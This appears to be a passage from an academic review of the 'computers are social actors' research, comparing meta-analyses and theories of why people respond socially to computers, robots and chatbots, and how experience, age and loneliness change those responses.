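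Of the types of cue, making a robot look more human had the weakest effect on social presence and trust, with an r of at most 0.12. Movement had a stronger effect, at 0.24 to 0.30 for social presence and 0.20 to 0.31 for trust. Language had a correlation of 0.22 with trust but only 0.12 with social presence. Facial cues such as smiles and eye contact seem to have had the strongest effect on social presence (0.69), but that figure comes from a single study of 24 people and is very weak evidence. The results for voice (0.16 and 0.13) come from comparisons such as human versus machine voices, so they are not evidence about gender stereotypes.

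The average correlation for social presence may be too high. It is 0.17 when studies are weighted by sample size and 0.27 when they are not, so the smaller studies tended to find larger effects. Selective publication can produce this pattern, although small laboratory studies might also use stronger cues. The trust studies do not show this pattern, since their average is 0.14 with or without weighting.

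Students were *less* sensitive to social cues than other participants when the outcome was trust, so the classic CASA experiments' reliance on students is unlikely to explain why their effects were so large. But Xu and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust only through behaviour, such as how people allocated resources, so their results concern what people said about a robot. Aharoni and Fridlund's experiment suggests that what people say about a robot can differ from how they act towards it.

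### What changes when the partner is human

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 studies that directly compared responses to machines and to people. The journal version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, appeared in 2026 with the same estimates. They included only studies that gave the machine and the human the same role and level of performance, though their voices and appearance could differ. In some studies the "human" was a program or an actor following a script, which was allowed if participants believed they were dealing with a person.

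In the table, a negative g means the response to the machine was weaker. I² is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

| Response | g | 95% interval | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour (acts that benefit the partner) | -0.65 | -0.82 to -0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement (moral acts, intentions and guilt) | -0.38 | -0.48 to -0.27 | 8 | 0% |
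| Perceived competence | -0.46 | -0.61 to -0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| Likeability | -0.35 | -0.54 to -0.16 | 28 | 88% |
| Behavioural trust (relying on the partner at some risk) | -0.02 | -0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Social alignment (such as taking advice) | 0.00 | -0.10 to 0.09 | 22 | 33% |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | -0.16 to 0.21 | 9 | 45% |

People gave less to machines than to humans and felt less bound by moral rules towards them. Only a few studies measured these gaps, but their results agree well. The gaps do not contradict Fogg and Nass, because their participants had no human to help.

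For trust, alignment and self-disclosure, the average differences are close to zero, and the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a medium difference in either direction. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For behavioural trust, the hypothesis of no difference predicted the data about 13 times better than the alternative. The alignment result also provides a comparison that the desert experiment lacked, and it suggests that people are about as willing to take advice from a machine as from an equally capable human.

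These equal responses don't support the media equation, because they could reflect either social treatment or a sensible judgement of quality. The review selected studies in which the computer and the human performed equally well, and a person who regards a computer purely as a tool would also rely on both equally in that case. Generosity is a better test, since a machine has no obvious use for a gift, and it shows the largest difference in behaviour.

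The averages for likeability and competence need more caution, because results varied a lot between studies. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap in likeability was -0.83 in games and -0.59 in service encounters such as hotel check-ins, but only -0.13 in ordinary conversation and slightly positive (0.10) when the partner was teaching. The last two estimates are imprecise. The gap was -0.54 when the machine and the human looked different, and -0.06 when they looked alike. A chatbot and a person look much the same through a text box, so the overall figure of -0.35 may exaggerate how much less people like a chatbot.

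Imagined encounters produced larger gaps between human and machine partners than live ones did on two measures. When participants read a description of a robot or an employee and said how they would respond, they expected much less rapport, empathy and similar qualities from the machine (-0.71). People who actually interacted with a partner reported no such gap (0.08, with an interval from -0.06 to 0.23). The gap in how much responsibility people assigned to the partner was also smaller in live encounters (-0.19, compared with -0.63 in imagined ones), though only three live studies measured it. Opinion surveys about chatbots may have the same problem, since people who have hardly used one are describing what they expect.

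Zhou and colleagues tested these influences one at a time, but some of them probably occur together. For example, studies with a physical robot are more likely to take place face to face, and a robot is more likely than a text chatbot to look different from its human counterpart, so the data cannot show which of these features lowers the ratings.

Research on customers has found similar results, with more data and in a narrower setting. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in roles that an employee might fill. Customers responded slightly less favourably to the machines overall (r = -0.127, equivalent to a d of about -0.26). The correlation was -0.122 for chatbots and -0.167 for robots. Average differences in behaviour, such as choosing the machine's advice or buying from the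 firm, were close to zero and not significant.

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but buy from them as they would from humans. There is too little evidence to conclude this about chatbots. Only seven of the effect sizes concern how customers of a chatbot behaved towards the firm, and their average has a margin of error of at least 0.2 in either direction, which is larger than the overall penalty. Fewer than a third of the studies in the full collection involved a real interaction.

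Their analysis also found that the penalty for chatbots relative to humans was smaller in studies where the chatbot had a name, but larger where it looked more human. For robots, both a name and a more human appearance went with a smaller penalty. These are comparisons between studies, so something else about the studies with named chatbots may explain the difference. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that every additional human feature brings a machine closer to a person. The 0.36 for social cues and the -0.35 for likeability come from different machines and different measures, so they don't show that a cue cancels the penalty.

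Chatbots compared better with human staff when the situation was embarrassing for the customer. CASA does not predict this, since customers who treated a chatbot like a person should find it just as uncomfortable to buy something embarrassing from it. The advantage seems to depend on customers remembering that nobody is there to judge them. Machines also did relatively better when the outcome was bad for the customer, perhaps for a similar reason, since a refusal from a program can feel less personal.

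The penalty for chatbots and algorithms was smaller in more recent studies, while the penalty for robots showed no significant change. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, suggests that customers react more negatively to machines because they are less familiar with them. If she is right, the penalty for chatbots should have shrunk further since June 2023, when Gelbrich and colleagues' data end.

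Language models are the main gap in the human-machine evidence. When Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, none that used generative AI met their criteria. Most machines in their data followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator. Most studies also involved a single session. Later experiments, such as Kleinert and colleagues', compare language models with people but are too recent for this analysis.

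Zhou and colleagues expect language models to narrow the gap in how likeable and capable machines seem, especially over repeated conversations, while the gap in generosity and moral concern may remain. They reason that generosity depends on what people think the partner is, which fluent conversation doesn't necessarily change. Their data partly support this. Likeability varied greatly with the machine's appearance and the task, while the gap in generosity was fairly constant. But only nine studies measured generosity, and none used a machine that could hold an open-ended conversation.

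## Explanations of the effects and what each predicts for chatbots

People take advice from a machine about as readily as from an equally capable person, yet they are less generous to it and feel less bound by moral rules towards it. An explanation of CASA has to fit both findings. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, which predict different things about fluent machines, experienced users and AI labels.

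### Human scripts and machine scripts

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon explained the Stanford results using scripts, which are remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations, such as ordering a drink at a bar. A cue from the computer, such as a question in ordinary language, leads the user to classify it as something that deserves a social response. This activates a script the user learned from dealing with people. The user then follows the script and ignores the signs that the computer is not a person. The user does not need to believe that the computer has feelings.

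Some of their evidence has little to do with social treatment. In one experiment they review, people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. People can make that mistake without seeing the television as a partner. The result supports the idea that people accept labels without thinking, but it also suggests that some mindless responses to machines aren't social.

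Nass and Moon expected computers with more human characteristics to evoke more social behaviour, so fluent language should strengthen the effects. Experience with computers should matter little, because people keep practising their social scripts on other people. An AI label should not matter much either, since the Stanford participants already knew they were using a computer. The label might make users stop and think, but they should go back to responding socially once the task takes up their attention.

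Gambino and colleagues agree that people respond mindlessly but question which script they use. After decades with computers, phones and voice assistants, people may have learned scripts specifically for machines. A cue would then lead the user to recognise a familiar kind of machine and do what has worked with that kind before. Someone who gives a smart speaker a curt order may be acting as mindlessly as someone who thanks it.

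Abuse of chatbots provides some evidence for this. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) describes a study by De Angeli and Brahnam of conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot. Users' insults and sexual comments differed from the curses people direct at a broken tool, but were also more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that people treat talking computers as "not quite an object and yet not quite human." Separate scripts for machines could produce this pattern. But users who know their insults are harmless may also be playing deliberately, which would not be mindless.

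If people have scripts for dealing with machines, a chatbot's fluency alone won't necessarily make them treat it more socially. A new user might type keywords into a chatbot, as into a search engine, then switch to full sentences after finding that they work better. Users' behaviour should first change with experience and then become more regular. An AI label should matter because users can choose a script based on it, and it should matter more to experienced users, whose machine scripts are better developed. None of the other explanations clearly predicts this difference. Gambino and colleagues also suggest that people could start applying machine scripts to each other, so that someone used to ordering a chatbot about becomes more abrupt with co-workers.

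A script inferred after an experiment can explain any result. A fair test would first record how experienced users behave with one chatbot, use that record to predict how they will treat another, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions based on the rules people follow with each other.

### The person behind the machine

Users may instead be responding to whoever made the machine. On this view, a cue such as a friendly sentence is a sign that somebody wrote it, and the user responds to the writer, with the computer serving only as a medium, like a letter.

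Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two studies to test whether people who respond socially to a computer are thinking of its programmer. In one, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people think of the programmer anyway. The other study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person communicating through the computer, and again the two groups differed.

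This is good evidence against the idea that people treat a computer exactly as they would treat its programmer. It is weaker evidence that the programmer plays no part, because mentioning programmers may turn a vague sense that somebody made the program into a vivid idea of a particular person. The result also fits poorly with the media equation, which predicts that people will respond to a computer and a human alike. Sundar and Nass needed people to respond differently to the two in order to refute the programmer explanation. The result is consistent with CASA, which requires only that people respond socially to the computer itself.

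Other studies suggest that users do not always see the physical machine as the source. Nass and Steuer (1993) varied the voice and the computer it came from separately, and found that the voice had more influence on how accurate and fair people thought an evaluation was. In Communications of the ACM, Nass described research in Japan in which people returned a computer's favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand. He attributed this to Japan's collectivist culture. The finding also shows that a social response can extend to a whole product line, and perhaps to the company behind it. *Human-What Interaction?* (Solomon and Wash, 2014) argues that users face many possible sources, including hardware, software, programmers and companies, and can attend to only some of them at a time.

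Language models weaken the link between the text and a programmer. Someone at Stanford wrote every sentence the tutor displayed, but nobody writes a chatbot's individual replies. If users are responding to a writer, their social responses should weaken as they learn this, however fluent the prose. An AI label should also weaken the responses of users who had imagined a person composing the replies, while naming the developer could strengthen social responses.

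An experimenter could test this by attributing the same chatbot to a charity that participants admire or to a company they dislike. If participants are being polite to the developer, they should be politer to the charity's chatbot. The experimenter would have to measure politeness rather than trust, since people have practical reasons to trust some developers more than others.

### Inferring a mind

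Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) treat anthropomorphism as an inference that some people have more reason to make than others. *Social Cognition Unbound* lists three main influences on it. "Elicited agent knowledge" is the knowledge that a thing brings to mind. People know more about humans than about any other agent, so a human-like voice or sentence brings humans to mind. "Sociality motivation" is the desire for company, and "effectance motivation" is the desire to understand and predict events. These two motives make the user more likely to rely on their knowledge about humans, and the user then responds to the mind they have inferred.

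People may need only a few human cues to treat a machine as having a mind. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* describes an experiment by Epley, Waytz and Heafner in which giving a driverless car a voice, a name and a gender was enough.

This theory, unlike that of mindless scripts, implies that the same chatbot will affect people very differently. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites research in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more, felt more emotionally connected to them and trusted them more. That fits the theory, but such correlations can't show that loneliness is the cause.

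The Stanford participants denied that they anthropomorphised computers, but they may have had a passing impression of a mind without believing in it afterwards. An experiment by Lee (2010) is stronger evidence against anthropomorphism as the explanation. Adding a cartoon character to a computer made it seem more attractive and trustworthy, but did not strengthen the effect of its flattery. If flattery works because people infer a mind behind it, the character should have strengthened the effect.

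For chatbots, the theory predicts that fluent language will strengthen social responses because it readily brings humans to mind. Experience should weaken these responses in most users as they learn how the machine behaves and have less need to explain it. Lonely users should be an exception because they still want company after a year of use. An AI label brings machines to mind, so it should weaken the inference that someone is there, but less so for people with a strong motive to make that inference. An average across all users could hide these differences, so researchers need to measure users' motives as well as their responses.

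### Believing that someone is there

The threshold model of social influence, which Blascovich and colleagues published in 2002, comes from research on virtual reality. It distinguishes avatars, which people control, from agents, which programs control. A figure influences a user socially once it crosses a threshold, and both realistic behaviour and the user's belief that a person controls it help it get there. A crude figure can influence a user who believes there is a person behind it, but a program has to behave very realistically to do the same.

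The threshold also depends on the response. Automatic reactions, such as stepping back from a figure that comes too close, have a low threshold and can occur even when people don't believe a human controls the figure. Deliberate responses, such as trying to make a good impression, have a much higher threshold. In one experiment with virtual figures, Bailenson and colleagues found that people kept a normal social distance from a computer-controlled figure only if its eyes followed them. Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth (2003) found that a virtual audience hindered people more on an unpractised task when they believed a person controlled the audience. An audience usually also improves performance on well-practised tasks, but the researchers did not find that effect with the human-controlled audience.

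Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, compared the threshold model with mindless scripts. Participants talked about themselves to a virtual listener. Half believed that a person controlled it and half that a program did. In both groups, the listener reacted to some participants as they spoke and not to others. Participants' beliefs hardly affected how they evaluated the listener or behaved towards it, whereas the listener's reactions affected both. The threshold model predicts that belief matters most when the figure behaves unrealistically, so the result favours mindless scripts.

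However, the listener asked little of the participants. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people's behaviour towards humans and machines differed most in acts that benefit the partner. Such acts are usually deliberate, so this finding fits the threshold model better. It also conflicts with Nass and Moon's statement that, with a few exceptions, people in their experiments had not responded more strongly to humans than to computers.

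The model is ambiguous about how realism works. Von der Pütten and colleagues say an agent must be so realistic that users cannot tell it from an avatar, but they also describe realism as compensating for the absence of a human. If realism works by misleading users, a truthful AI label should remove the deliberate responses, however good the conversation is. If it works by compensating for the missing human, a fluent chatbot could elicit those responses even from people who know it is an AI.

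### The predictions compared

Most of these theories predate modern language models, so the table extends their reasoning to cases that their authors did not consider.

| Explanation | More fluent language | More experience | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless human scripts | Stronger social responses | Little change | Little effect, perhaps a brief reminder |
| Response to the programmer | Weaker, if users know that nobody wrote the reply | Weaker as users learn this | Weaker, unless it draws attention to the developer |
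| Motivated anthropomorphism | Stronger, with large differences between people | Weaker for most, less so for lonely users | Weaker, less so for lonely users |
| Scripts learned for machines | No fixed direction; users adopt what works | Behaviour changes, then settles | A clear effect that grows with experience |
| Threshold model | Little change in automatic responses; deliberate ones rise if realism compensates | Little change in automatic responses; deliberate ones fall if users stop mistaking the machine for a person | Little effect on automatic responses; a large one on deliberate responses unless realism compensates |

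Labelling the partner as an AI is the best way to separate the theories, but the result depends on what the other participants are told. If one group is told that the partner is an AI and another that it is human, a difference between them could come from warmth towards the human or coolness towards the AI. A third group with no label would help, although many of its members will now assume that fluent text comes from a machine.

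More than one explanation could be right. A user might greet a chatbot out of habit, confide in it because they are lonely, and still refuse it a share of ten euros because they know no person will receive the money. Measuring only one of these responses isn't enough to choose between the theories in general.

### Which cues are enough?

Nass and his colleagues never established how many cues it takes to produce a social response. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, try to answer this by ranking cues. They call a cue "primary" if it is enough on its own to make people perceive a social actor, and their main examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape. "Secondary" cues, such as language, size, movement and a machine-like voice, are not enough on their own. They expect the quality of cues to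 matter more than their number.

Lombard and Xu put language in the weaker group of cues, arguing that its effect depends on the wording. For example, a bottle labelled "drink me" may evoke more of a social response than one labelled "drink it". In the article for Communications of the ACM, by contrast, Nass put language first in a list of eight cues, each of which he expected to trigger polite behaviour. A chatbot would probably evoke a social response under either account, because Lombard and Xu think responsiveness should also be sufficient by itself. For a text chatbot, responsiveness includes the timing of its answers and how closely they follow from what the user wrote.

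The evidence for the ranking is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' later meta-analysis of robots, a more human appearance had the weakest effect on social presence and trust, although human shape is supposed to be a primary cue. Movement, a secondary cue, had a stronger effect on both. This does not refute the ranking, since a cue could be sufficient by itself and still add little to a robot that already has several others. But it gives designers no reason to expect that adding a face will have a greater effect than improving the conversation.

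Lombard and Xu's theory is also hard to test as a whole. They hold that every media technology has some potential to seem social, and that people can treat machines differently from humans just as they treat strangers differently from friends. So a difference in how people treat humans and machines never counts against the theory. Their claims about particular cues are more useful because they can be proved wrong. For example, adding a human voice to a text chatbot should clearly strengthen social responses.

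### The ceiling problem

To measure a cue's effect, an experimenter compares versions of the machine with and without it. Experimenters can remove a chatbot's name, picture or voice, but not its conversational language, because a language model that does not converse is a different product. If language is the strongest cue, as Nass's list may suggest, even the plainest chatbot already has most of what makes people respond socially. Adding a name may then do little because the response is near its maximum.

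A simple model illustrates this. Suppose that the cues have a combined strength c, and that the response, as a share of its maximum, is

$$R(c) = 1 - e^{-c}$$

Suppose also that a name adds 0.5 to c. The name then raises the response from 39% to 63% of the maximum for a 1990s text tutor that starts at 0.5, but only from 95% to 97% for a language model that starts at 3. The second gain is about twelve times smaller, so an experiment would need roughly 150 times as many participants to detect it with the same reliability. These numbers are invented, but any curve that flattens out will give a similar pattern.

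A study that adds an avatar to a language model and finds no effect therefore doesn't show that people have stopped responding to social cues. But defenders of CASA can already attribute a null result with an old machine to too few cues. If they can also invoke a ceiling and attribute one with a new machine to too many, no comparison of cues can count against the theory.

A group with a human partner can help show whether a ceiling on generosity explains why giving a chatbot a name has no effect. Suppose that people give two euros to a plain chatbot, two to a chatbot with a name, and five to a human. People are willing to give much more than two euros, so a general ceiling can't explain the result. If all three partners receive five euros, a ceiling is plausible. Generosity is a better measure for such tests than trust or willingness to take advice, because the average gap between humans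 and machines on those two measures is already close to zero.

Experimenters can also vary language without removing it, for example by having a model give the same facts in warm, informal sentences in which it calls itself "I", in neutral sentences, or in a bare list. Lombard and Xu cite studies in which informal and warm language drew stronger social responses than formal or cold language. But a list may also be quicker to read or leave out an explanation that the sentences contained, so people with no stake in the result should first check that the versions are equally informative and easy to use.

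### Conventions and compliance

All five explanations assume that people respond socially to computers. Critics can object that some of these responses are only conventions of conversation. A sentence is the obvious way to answer a question, whether a person or a computer asks it. Moon (2000) found that people revealed more intimate information to a computer that had first revealed something about itself. This looks like reciprocity, but the computer's disclosure also showed people what kind of answer was wanted, much as a sample answer on a form does.

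A related objection is that participants do what they think the experimenter wants, guided by hints that psychologists call demand characteristics. In the politeness experiment, a student who heard the tutor praise itself and then had to rate it could easily have concluded that the experimenter expected a high rating.

In his article for Communications of the ACM, Nass relied partly on his participants' denials of being polite to a computer, but he also pointed out that they could take as long as they liked over their ratings. He contrasted them with drivers who plead with a car to start and know they are doing it. The denials are weak evidence, though, because experts may deny being polite to a computer if they think it would look foolish, and in the same article Nass called the link between what people say they do and what they do "quite weak".

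The design of the experiments is a better defence. Each participant normally sees only one version of the machine, so they can't easily guess which comparison the researcher is making. Conventions and demand should also affect both versions equally unless the cue itself changes them. A general wish to cooperate cannot explain why people do more work for a computer that helped them than for another computer with the same request. In the desert experiment, telling students that they belonged to the "blue team" hinted broadly at what the researchers hoped to see. Students who were simply trying to please should have acted on the hint, but it had no detectable effect.

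This defence does not cover Moon's study, where the computer's disclosures changed the convention along with the cue because they also served as example answers. To separate the two, researchers could show a control group equally personal answers, attributed to earlier participants, before the computer asked its questions. If this group revealed as much as the people who received the computer's disclosures, reciprocity would not be needed to explain the result.

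Researchers can check for demand effects by describing the procedure to people who have not taken part and asking how they think a participant is expected to behave. If their guesses match the results, compliance remains a possible explanation. Putting real money at stake also helps, since someone who would give a kinder rating to please a researcher may be less willing to lose money to do so. Logs of ordinary chatbot use remove the experimenter's influence, but conversational conventions can still affect how people respond.

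## How experience, expertise and novelty change the effects

Nass and Moon expected people to keep responding socially to computers however much they used them. Under most rival explanations, the responses should weaken, or at least change, as people get used to a machine. Getting used to a machine can mean that the technology has existed for a long time, that a particular person has used it for a long time, that the person understands how it works, or that the person belongs to a generation that grew up with it. These often go together, but not always. A retired engineer who grew up without a computer and first used a chatbot last week may understand chatbots better than a teenager who uses one every day.

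A novelty effect is a response that is strong because a technology is new to its users and weakens as they get used to it. Heyselaar uses this effect to explain the politeness in the original Stanford experiment, which she failed to replicate in 2022. The Stanford students used computers mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. She suggests that today's chatbots and robots may also stop seeming social within a generation.

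### Why two dates are not enough

Familiarity changed in each of these senses between the two experiments. By the second, desktop computers had been around for nearly three decades longer. The participants in 2022, whose average age was under 23, belonged to a generation that had grown up with them and had probably used them for longer. They may have had less technical understanding, however, since many of the Stanford participants wrote their own programs, while Heyselaar recruited from her university's general pool of volunteers.

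More statistics would not solve this problem, because of a simple identity:

$$\text{year of birth} = \text{year of experiment} - \text{age}$$

If both experiments test people of about 20, the participants in the later one were also born later, so a difference between generations can't be separated from an effect of the technology's age. Testing a group of 50-year-olds in 2022 would have helped, since they belong to the same generation as the Stanford students. If they had been polite to the computer and the 20-year-olds tested that year had not, generation would be the likelier explanation. If neither group had been polite, the likelier explanation would be the age of the technology or the participants' years of use.

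Heyselaar also sorts earlier studies by how new their machines were. People responded socially to a car navigation system in 2005, to the voice assistant Alexa and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to automated surveys in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This sorting is doubtful, since few people had talked to a robot by 2021. Researchers can explain any failure to find a social response by saying the machine was no longer new, unless they measure how new it is to participants before seeing the results.

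She has better evidence from research on robot tutors, where children at first learned more from the robot than from traditional teaching but lost that advantage after three weeks. The robot stayed the same while the children got used to it. But the research measured learning, and children can keep treating a robot socially after it becomes less exciting.

### Experienced users can respond more strongly

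In a 2004 experiment on flattery by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, experienced computer users were more likely than inexperienced ones to treat a computer as a person. Most people expect the opposite, according to an informal survey by the same researchers. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that when a computer flattered experienced participants, they tended to believe it, felt better and judged its performance more favourably. Inexperienced participants did not show this pattern. Johnson and Gardner explain the difference by "overlearning", meaning that people who have practised a task for long enough pay less attention to it. On this account, experienced users pay less attention when using a computer, and so are more likely to follow a social script without thinking.

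Johnson and Gardner then tested 60 students at the University of Queensland on two tasks: the desert problem and rating how well words such as "emotive" described a passage from a novel. Nass and colleagues had found no effect of a team label, but their participants had heard of only one team, so Johnson and Gardner set up a red team and a blue team. Some students worked alone, some were on a team of people, and some were on a team that also included the computers, which had cards and screen borders in the team's colour.

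*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) found no significant effects of teams across all 60 students. The researchers then split the sample by self-reported experience. The 32 less experienced students still showed no significant effects, but the 28 more experienced students did. They enjoyed both tasks more on either kind of team than alone. On average, they also responded more negatively to the computer when it was a teammate.

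| Measure | Experience | Alone | Human team | Team with computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the computer's information | Low | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| | High | 6.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | Low | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| | High | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Distance of the final desert ranking from the computer's | Low | 27.0 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| | High | 20.8 | 13.7 | 32.7 |

Johnson and Gardner had predicted that a computer teammate would have more influence. When it had less, they suggested the "black sheep effect" as an explanation, in which members of a group are especially hard on one of their own who reflects badly on it. On this reading, experienced users rejected the computer *because* they accepted it as a member of the team. That is possible, but if both warmth and hostility towards a teammate count as social treatment, it is hard to see what result could have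 counted against the media equation. The students may instead have found a computer teammate ridiculous. Johnson and Gardner reply that this would not explain why only the experienced students reacted, but experienced users may be the most likely to find the idea ridiculous.

Testing the two halves separately also does not show that they differ from each other. That difference can be estimated roughly from the averages and F statistics, assuming that scores varied equally in both halves. The effect of being on a team with a computer, compared with working alone, differed between the halves by about three standard errors for the quality of information, but by only about one and a half for the desert ranking, which is the better measure of behaviour. With around nine experienced students in each condition, neither estimate is reliable. Experience was also measured by a single self-rating, which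 may partly reflect technical training or confidence, since 25 of the 60 students came from engineering, science and architecture.

If these results hold, they contradict the simple idea that social responses wear off as people spend more time with computers, but not Heyselaar's narrower claim. A student in 2004 could have used computers for ten years without being flattered by one, so the flattery could still have been new to them.

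Reeves and Nass denied that youth or inexperience explained people's social responses to computers. Children are a useful test of this because most have spent less time with computers than adults. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, ran experiments on praise, politeness and team formation with both children and adults, and found little evidence of media equation effects in the children. They responded positively whether or not the computer praised them or otherwise behaved socially. This counts against the view that inexperience produces the effects, but it may also reflect a measurement problem, because praise can't raise a child's scores if they are already high. In her advice to designers, Chiasson does say that team formation influenced the children's behavior, although text praise was of no use.

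### The same chatbot, day after day

Researchers need to test the same people repeatedly to find out whether novelty wears off. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk seven times over three weeks to Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot. Most were students, according to Tilburg University, where both researchers work. Participants reported low feelings of friendship, and scores for intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation. Croes and Antheunis attribute this partly to novelty wearing off after the first conversation, as the chatbot became predictable and less enjoyable to talk to.

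Predictability is a more specific explanation than novelty for why users lose interest in a chatbot. A user may lose interest in Mitsuku because it is no longer new, or because they have discovered how little it can say. They would lose interest in a language model just as quickly if novelty is the reason, but not if predictability is, because a language model can keep giving apt replies on new subjects.

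Users of Replika, a companion chatbot app, showed a different pattern. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* reports twelve weeks of interviews with 25 users, whose relationships with the chatbot formed gradually and varied widely. But the study had no comparison group, and people who use a companion app may be more open to such a relationship than students who talk to Mitsuku for an experiment.

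Ratings also rose in a much larger study with a language model, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Its 992 participants discussed relationship problems with the model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Perceived closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session. Participants' ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, so they were not just rating everything higher.

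Memory does not explain the rise in closeness. Akbulut and colleagues included a group whose model kept nothing from one day to the next, and closeness rose about as fast in that group as in the groups with personalised models. This comparison is useful because personalised chatbots adapt to their users. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that someone on their 500th conversation with one is dealing with a different machine from the one they met on their tenth, so it is hard to say whether the user or the chatbot has changed.

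The rise may have other explanations. Each day had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. If everyone took the topics in the same order, the later ones may have suited the model better. The analysis also covers only people who finished, and those who came to like the model less may have been more likely to leave. Fewer than 10% dropped out, however, so this probably does not explain the whole rise. A larger limitation is that five days may be too short for people to get bored.

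The contrast with Mitsuku therefore has several possible causes. The language model was more fluent, but participants also used it for a shorter period and asked it for advice instead of making small talk. Many people were also already using chatbots by 2026, so they may have had less initial excitement to lose.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai to talk with a new, plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it differently from their own companions, but their ratings of the two began to converge in the third week.

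These users were already familiar with the technology, so they must have been getting used to this particular chatbot, or it was adapting to them, since it could draw on their earlier conversations from the second week on. Dropouts could also explain part of the convergence, as only 84 people remained in the final week. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. This fits Gambino and colleagues' idea that people learn scripts for one machine and apply them to the next, although some people may just give high ratings to any chatbot.

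### Heavy use, technical knowledge and age

Regular use does not seem to remove the impression that a language model is human-like. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, people who used language models at least weekly rated how human-like the interactions typically felt. Of these users, 12.1% chose "not at all", 44.9% "slightly", 36.2% "moderately" and 5.3% "completely". Without the same figures for people who rarely use the models, we cannot tell whether these impressions grew or faded with use.

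Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked people to judge passages of AI-generated text. Those who used chatbots more often, and those who knew more about language models, were more likely to see signs of consciousness. The AI seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less conscious in passages that emphasised knowledge.

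This correlation goes against the common assumption that people stop seeing a mind in a machine once they learn how it works, but it doesn't establish cause. Frequent use may make a chatbot seem more conscious, or people who already find chatbots mind-like and interesting may use them and read about them more. Judging a machine to be conscious is also different from treating it socially. Reeves and Nass's participants treated computers socially while denying that they were conscious, so an expert could deny that a chatbot is conscious and still soften a complaint to it.

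People have described AI in more human terms as the technology has aged. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, recruiting about a thousand people in each of twelve months. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Over the period, the metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%.

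Sixteen months is too short for one generation to replace another, so generational change cannot explain the rise. People's growing experience, better models or media coverage of AI could explain it. The rise is hard to reconcile with a novelty effect that fades within weeks, unless new users and new models kept renewing the novelty. However, the metaphor someone uses does not show how they behave towards a chatbot.

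Older Americans were more likely than younger ones to describe AI in human terms. They may do so because they grew up before machines could talk, because they have used chatbots less, or because of something about age itself. A survey of one period cannot separate these explanations, and neither can two experiments with students.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, provide some weaker evidence on age. They randomly assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 78 who completed the study with Replika, older participants attributed more human qualities to it in one statistical model. However, the predictors in that model were selected from 29 candidates, far too many for 78 people, and age was not retained in a more conservative model. Affinity for technology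 was not a significant predictor in either model. More favourable attitudes towards AI and the belief that AI can act and plan were significant in both, so what people think of AI may matter more than how much they enjoy using technology.

### Lonely users

The theory of motivated anthropomorphism predicts that people who want company will see more of a mind in a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found almost no correlation between participants' loneliness on the first day and how human they later thought Replika was (0.03). But participants who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company *right now* tended to think it more human (a correlation of 0.40). With 78 participants, the margins of error are wide, roughly -0.19 to 0.25 for loneliness and 0.19 to 0.57 for the desire to connect.

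Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chronic loneliness can make people distrust others, withdraw, and stop seeking the company they lack. If so, the theory may be right about motivation, but loneliness is a poor measure of it. In the group that played word games instead of using the chatbot, the desire for company did not predict how human people thought the games were, although they did attribute some human qualities to them. This suggests the chatbot offered something that people who wanted company could respond to.

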